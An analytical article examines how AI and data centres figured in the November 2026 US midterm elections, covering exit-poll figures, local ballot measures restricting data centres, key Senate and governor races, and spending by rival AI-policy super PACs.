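People were still arguing about whether a mass movement on AI was a good idea when Americans voted on 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, gaining Senate seats in states as Republican as Texas and South Carolina. On the same day, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres and nearly always chose to restrict them. Many politicians called the whole election a verdict on AI, but the local votes support that claim far better than the congressional races do.

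### One exit poll behind many headlines

Most of the "exit poll" figures that newspapers and broadcasters quoted come from a single survey, which the research firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press and six television networks. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* describes the design. From 22 October until election day, SSRS set out to interview about 75,000 voters across all 50 states. It drew some at random from lists of registered voters, some from its own randomly recruited panel, and others from a commercial panel that recruits partly through internet advertising. On election day, interviewers aimed to question about 25,000 more people at polling places in 15 states, including Ohio and Texas. SSRS then combined the two sets of interviews.

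The national tables in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) are based on nearly 80,000 interviews, though SSRS asked some questions in only half of them. At that size, chance shifts a national percentage by less than a point, even after heavy weighting, and question wording matters much more.

SSRS asked voters how much AI and data centres had mattered to their vote for Congress. Twenty-three per cent called them "crucial" and another 33 per cent a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), and the total of 56 per cent made headlines. But voters could call every issue crucial, and many did. More than half called government corruption crucial, and almost as many said the same of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*).

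The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, compared the exit poll with two surveys that made people choose among issues.

| Question | Result for AI and data centres |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in the vote for Congress (*New York Times*/Siena, October) | Under 1% |
| Rank among 11 issues (Gallup) | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Crucial factor (exit poll) | 23% |
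| Crucial or major factor (exit poll) | 56% |

Cato concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election for many of them. The think tank has an interest in that reading, but the figures support it. Very few voters would still have ranked AI above every other issue, though a majority had come to give it some weight.

Reports also disagree about how many voters expect AI to do society more harm than good. Some give 57 per cent, while a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit gives two-thirds and credits NBC's exit poll. NBC shares the SSRS survey with the other networks, so the gap can't come from different samples. The figures would agree if about one voter in seven gave neither answer, because 57 per cent of all voters would then be two-thirds of those who took a side. Another possible cause is that the networks revised their percentages as votes came in. The lower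 figure is safer for voters as a whole. Cato reports 58 per cent in Ohio, 56 in Texas and 55 in Mississippi, and in the October poll for ABC and the *Washington Post*, 57 per cent of adults called AI bad for society.

### The ballot measures

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to an article by survey researchers in The Conversation (2026). Other counts differ slightly, but in each the industry won only one or two measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites one tracker with 45 measures, of which 33 had passed, six were ahead, one had failed and five had no results yet. A second tracker listed 46, including 13 that would have allowed data centres, and voters were rejecting 11 of those. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that opponents won 43 of 44. The trackers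 don't agree on which measures to include, and The Conversation's count includes a Kansas measure on battery storage.

Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and Maine had the next largest number on the ballot. Some were permanent bans, while others paused construction for a few months or required officials to get public approval.

| Place | What the measure did | Result |
|---|---|---|
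| Granville, Ohio | Banned all data centres | Over 82% in favour |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Banned data centres above 25 megawatts, including one Amazon had planned for $2 billion | Over 78% in favour |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Banned data centres above 25 megawatts | Over 76% in favour |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restricted data centres | Nearly 80% in favour |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Would have required public hearings before large industrial projects | Failed |

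The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also lists a Kansas measure that bans, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and lets only another public vote reverse the ban. The Harwood measure, the one clear defeat, was milder than most of those that passed. It would only have required the town to hold hearings, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

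Upper Sandusky shows how few people such a campaign needs. After Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre there, residents worked with lawyers on an ordinance banning large data centres and collected 301 signatures to put it on the ballot. Officials accepted 192 and then told the organisers that the city charter required 212. With hours left before the deadline, volunteers went out again and finished with 229. This fits Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily, but it goes against Schattschneider's advice that the weaker side should widen the conflict. These residents did better in a small arena, where 212 signatures were enough to put the ban on the ballot.

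Citizens, not officials, started more than half the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opponents therefore chose the places and often the wording, so the results are not representative of the country. Even so, 77 per cent of people voting on these measures rejected data centres, and 76 per cent of voters nationally told the exit poll they would oppose one in their community. What people said and what they did matched much more closely here than in the petition experiment, where only about one in 15 people who promised to sign did so. Voting on a measure takes almost no extra effort for someone already filling in a ballot.

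Capital B also repeats a claim that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The ratio comes from Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, so it warrants some caution.

These votes were about data centres, and most opponents had local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation, researchers asked those who opposed data centres to explain why in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. But voters who think AI will help society are more open to having a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

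The measures may not slow the industry much by themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. A company blocked in one town can usually try another. State governments could do more, and in two large states the winning candidates for governor had promised to do so.

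### Ohio and Texas

In Ohio, the crypto industry's super PAC had spent over $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown in 2024. In 2026 he ran for the state's other Senate seat against the Republican Jon Husted. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" because Husted had courted technology companies as lieutenant governor. Conservation groups attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data-centre developers, and the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that the subject was an "anchor" around his neck. Brown won by 50 to 45 per cent. Amy Acton, who supported a statewide moratorium on data centres, won the governorship.

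In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to switch off an automatic system. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium, and won the election. In the race for the open Senate seat, Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, another Republican who had changed his position on data centres, by 55 to 43 per cent.

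Neither state's result looks like proof that the issue wins elections when compared with the rest of the country. Brown lost by a little under four points in 2024 and won by five in 2026, a swing of about nine. Republicans won the national House vote by under three points in 2024, and ABC's tables imply that Democrats won it by about ten in 2026, a larger swing. The comparison is rough because Brown had run well ahead of his party in 2024 and had less ground to gain, but it gives no sign of a special Ohio effect. AI did not matter more to voters there either. According to Cato, the share calling it a crucial or major factor was 55 per cent in Ohio, 57 in Texas and 53 in Mississippi, against 56 nationally.

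One reason may be that Democrats ran on this subject nearly everywhere. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. If so, voters in Ohio heard much the same message as voters elsewhere, so comparing states can't isolate its effect.

Texas swung further than the country as a whole, but some of its candidates had troubles that had little to do with AI, and a great deal of unwelcome money was spent there. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million in the state in support of Republicans. Hinojosa had made an issue of data centres, and Abbott's reversal may have made voters trust him less, but nobody can say how many of her votes came from either.

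### Did AI move votes for Congress?

Voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democratic House candidates by 66 to 31 per cent, a much wider margin than the electorate's. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call most issues important in 2026, so a group of voters who call any issue crucial will already contain many Democrats. The margin is therefore not enough to show that AI turned people into Democratic voters, though advocates can read it that way.

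We can roughly estimate how much of the margin this explains by assuming that the exit poll's "crucial" group had the same party mix as the voters who told Pew in October that AI was very important to their vote, and that everyone in it voted as others in their party did. The voting figures come from ABC's tables, which count people who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Party | Share of voters | Called AI very important (Pew) | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican |
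|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 48% | 54% | 97% | 2% |
| Republicans | 44% | 34% | 6% | 92% |
| Independents | 8% | 44% (assumed) | 55% | 33% |

Multiplying the second and third columns shows that the group was about 58 per cent Democrats, 34 per cent Republicans and 8 per cent independents. If AI changed nobody's vote, such a group would back Democrats by about 63 to 35. The real margin was seven points wider. Since the group made up 23 per cent of voters, those seven points contribute about 1.6 points to the Democrats' national lead of roughly ten. The extra margin could be the effect of AI on the people who cared most about it, or just the result of comparing two polls with different wording. This estimate would also miss anyone whom AI had persuaded to join a party.

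The Conversation's researchers ran a more careful version of the same test on their August survey. People who opposed data centres preferred the local Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 per cent. Opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic when the researchers compared people of similar party, ideology and demographic background. They suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

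That wording is about as strong as the evidence allows. The article doesn't give the size of the remaining relationship, and a single survey can't show which attitude came first. Donald Trump spent the year promoting data centres, so a voter who had grown angry with him over prices might have turned against data centres as well. The controls would not catch this, because two independents of the same age, education and ideology can differ in how angry they are with him over prices. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area and voted Republican anyway.

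The rival explanation is the economy and Trump himself. In the exit poll, about two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted Democratic. That group made up 53 per cent of the electorate, nearly the entire Democratic vote. Partisan loyalty biases answers here too, so the figure overstates the effect of economic anger, but no plausible estimate for AI comes near it. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and listed his tariffs, his immigration policy and the war with Iran among the things most voters disliked.

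People who want AI regulated have reached similar conclusions. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in his newsletter Transformer the morning after the election, that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He had reason to hope it had. A small effect can still decide a close race, and on 4 November ABC reported that dozens of votes separated the candidates for Mississippi's Senate seat, though almost any factor could have decided a race that close.

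### Why both networks stayed out of close races

The rival donor networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had little to do with this. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

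The Intercept attributes the industry's retreat to public hostility, which was plain by then. More ordinary reasons apply to both networks. Advertising seems to persuade primary voters more than general-election voters, and a group that claims to support both parties offends one of them whenever it enters a close race in November. By the end of June, Public First's super PACs had also spent most of the money they had raised, largely on Alex Bores's primary. A network that had always planned to buy influence in primaries would have stopped at about the same time.

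Leading the Future also had trouble with its own donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the network's October filing reported no new contributions in the third quarter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew the offer after the company's employees, who had grown angrier after the campaign against Bores, objected. In October a spokesman for Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said that Conway would not give again. AI company staff had helped fund the other side in New York, and their objections to Brockman's second donation also cut off money to the industry's side.

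Leading the Future still had over $20 million, so a lack of money doesn't explain its caution. The recent spending that Hashim and Irwin examined went mostly to uncompetitive races. It included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

South Carolina was the main exception. Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million in the last weeks trying to save Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had campaigned for phone-free schools and stronger online protections for children. Brad Carson of Public First said the race showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result doesn't establish that, because Republicans lost ground nationwide and Graham was already in trouble when the money arrived. Hashim called South Carolina the only competitive race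 Leading the Future had entered, but the network had also backed Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi.

Candidates talked about the subject far more than the two networks did. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew article that draws on a *Politico* investigation, counts 659 Democratic advertisements mentioning data centres and 387 attacking technology companies, at a total cost of more than $103 million. No Democratic advertisement had mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024.

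### What the win counts measure

After the election both networks claimed success. The Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit gives their totals.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own figures | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Won seats | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |
| Win rate | 59% | 85% |

These totals are much higher than other published figures. Hashim and Irwin counted only $28.4 million from Leading the Future by mid-October, and ynet gives $44.4 million for all pro-regulation groups and $27.9 million for the industry's groups. The smaller figures probably cover only what committees reported spending for or against federal candidates. The larger ones may also include grants to other groups, state races and advertisements that don't mention an election. Even the larger totals are modest beside the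 crypto industry's $166 million or the more than $445 million that Musk spent.

The win rates seem to favour Leading the Future, but they mostly reflect which races it chose. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats, where the favourite wins 97 per cent of the time, and that the other eight had an even chance. A group whose money changed nothing would expect

(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.5) = 38.8 + 4 = 42.8 wins,

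or about 43. Luck would often move the total by two in either direction, so 41 wins is what one would expect from a network with no effect at all. The same goes for Public First. If all 17 of its candidates had even chances, it would expect eight or nine wins, and ten is well within the range of luck.

A better measure than win rate would be the number of wins minus the sum of the candidates' chances of winning before the money arrived. A group that backs ten candidates with a 20 per cent chance each and sees four of them win has done two better than expected, with a win rate of only 40 per cent. Honest forecasts for primaries are hard to get before anyone knows where the money is going.

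Helping a candidate win also does little for a group if the winner then opposes its policies. Leading the Future's affiliates spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Public First's clearest gains are two candidates it helped win House seats who had already worked on the kind of law it wants: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. In a safe Democratic seat such as Wiener's, though, the alternative was probably another Democrat who also favoured regulation.

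### Since the election

Each side drew the lesson that suited it. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and predicted that candidates of both parties would have to take a critical position on technology by 2028. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded with the reasonable point that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and said that anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. Some Republicans blamed their own party's message. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to.

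Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Leading the Future hoped to use Bores's defeat as a threat, but if Jacquez is right, that threat is now much weaker. The exit poll gives members some reason to fear voters, but they could equally conclude from Cato's figures that few people will vote them out over AI.

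Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws than in the FRONTIER Act. He reasons that Democrats need only four Republican votes in the Senate, that Republicans will now defy Trump more readily, and that AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering a Congress they will have to deal with. The forecast is bold because it depends on all of this and on the signature of a president who has resisted most regulation. Cato expects Congress to stall on the large federal questions under divided government but agree on narrower subjects, such as privacy and children's use of chatbots, while states pass more of their own laws.

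Democrats are also less united than their majorities suggest. *Transformer*'s reporters describe several camps in Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*:

- Progressives around Bernie Sanders want moratoriums on data centres and taxes to protect workers.
- Business-friendly members prefer deals in which developers compensate communities, and would slow advanced AI development instead of banning it.
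- Another group would begin with measures that most people accept, such as making the disclosure rules of California and New York national.
- Others have adopted the AI safety groups' demands for independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

Many new members have no settled position. One party insider told the reporters, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

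The data-centre votes have strengthened the first camp. Sanders took them as grounds for a national ban, although local opponents of particular projects had not voted on one. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor" of something larger, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives. Some members of the new Congress have also voiced fear of losing control of AI, though this concern is less prominent. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, had called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, and Jon Ossoff raised the risk of human extinction in his victory speech in Georgia.

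Technology shares fell at once, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, and Musk again raised the idea of putting data centres in space. Within days, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas. American opponents of data centres kept going, with further local votes due in Arkansas on 1 December and in North Dakota on 15 December.
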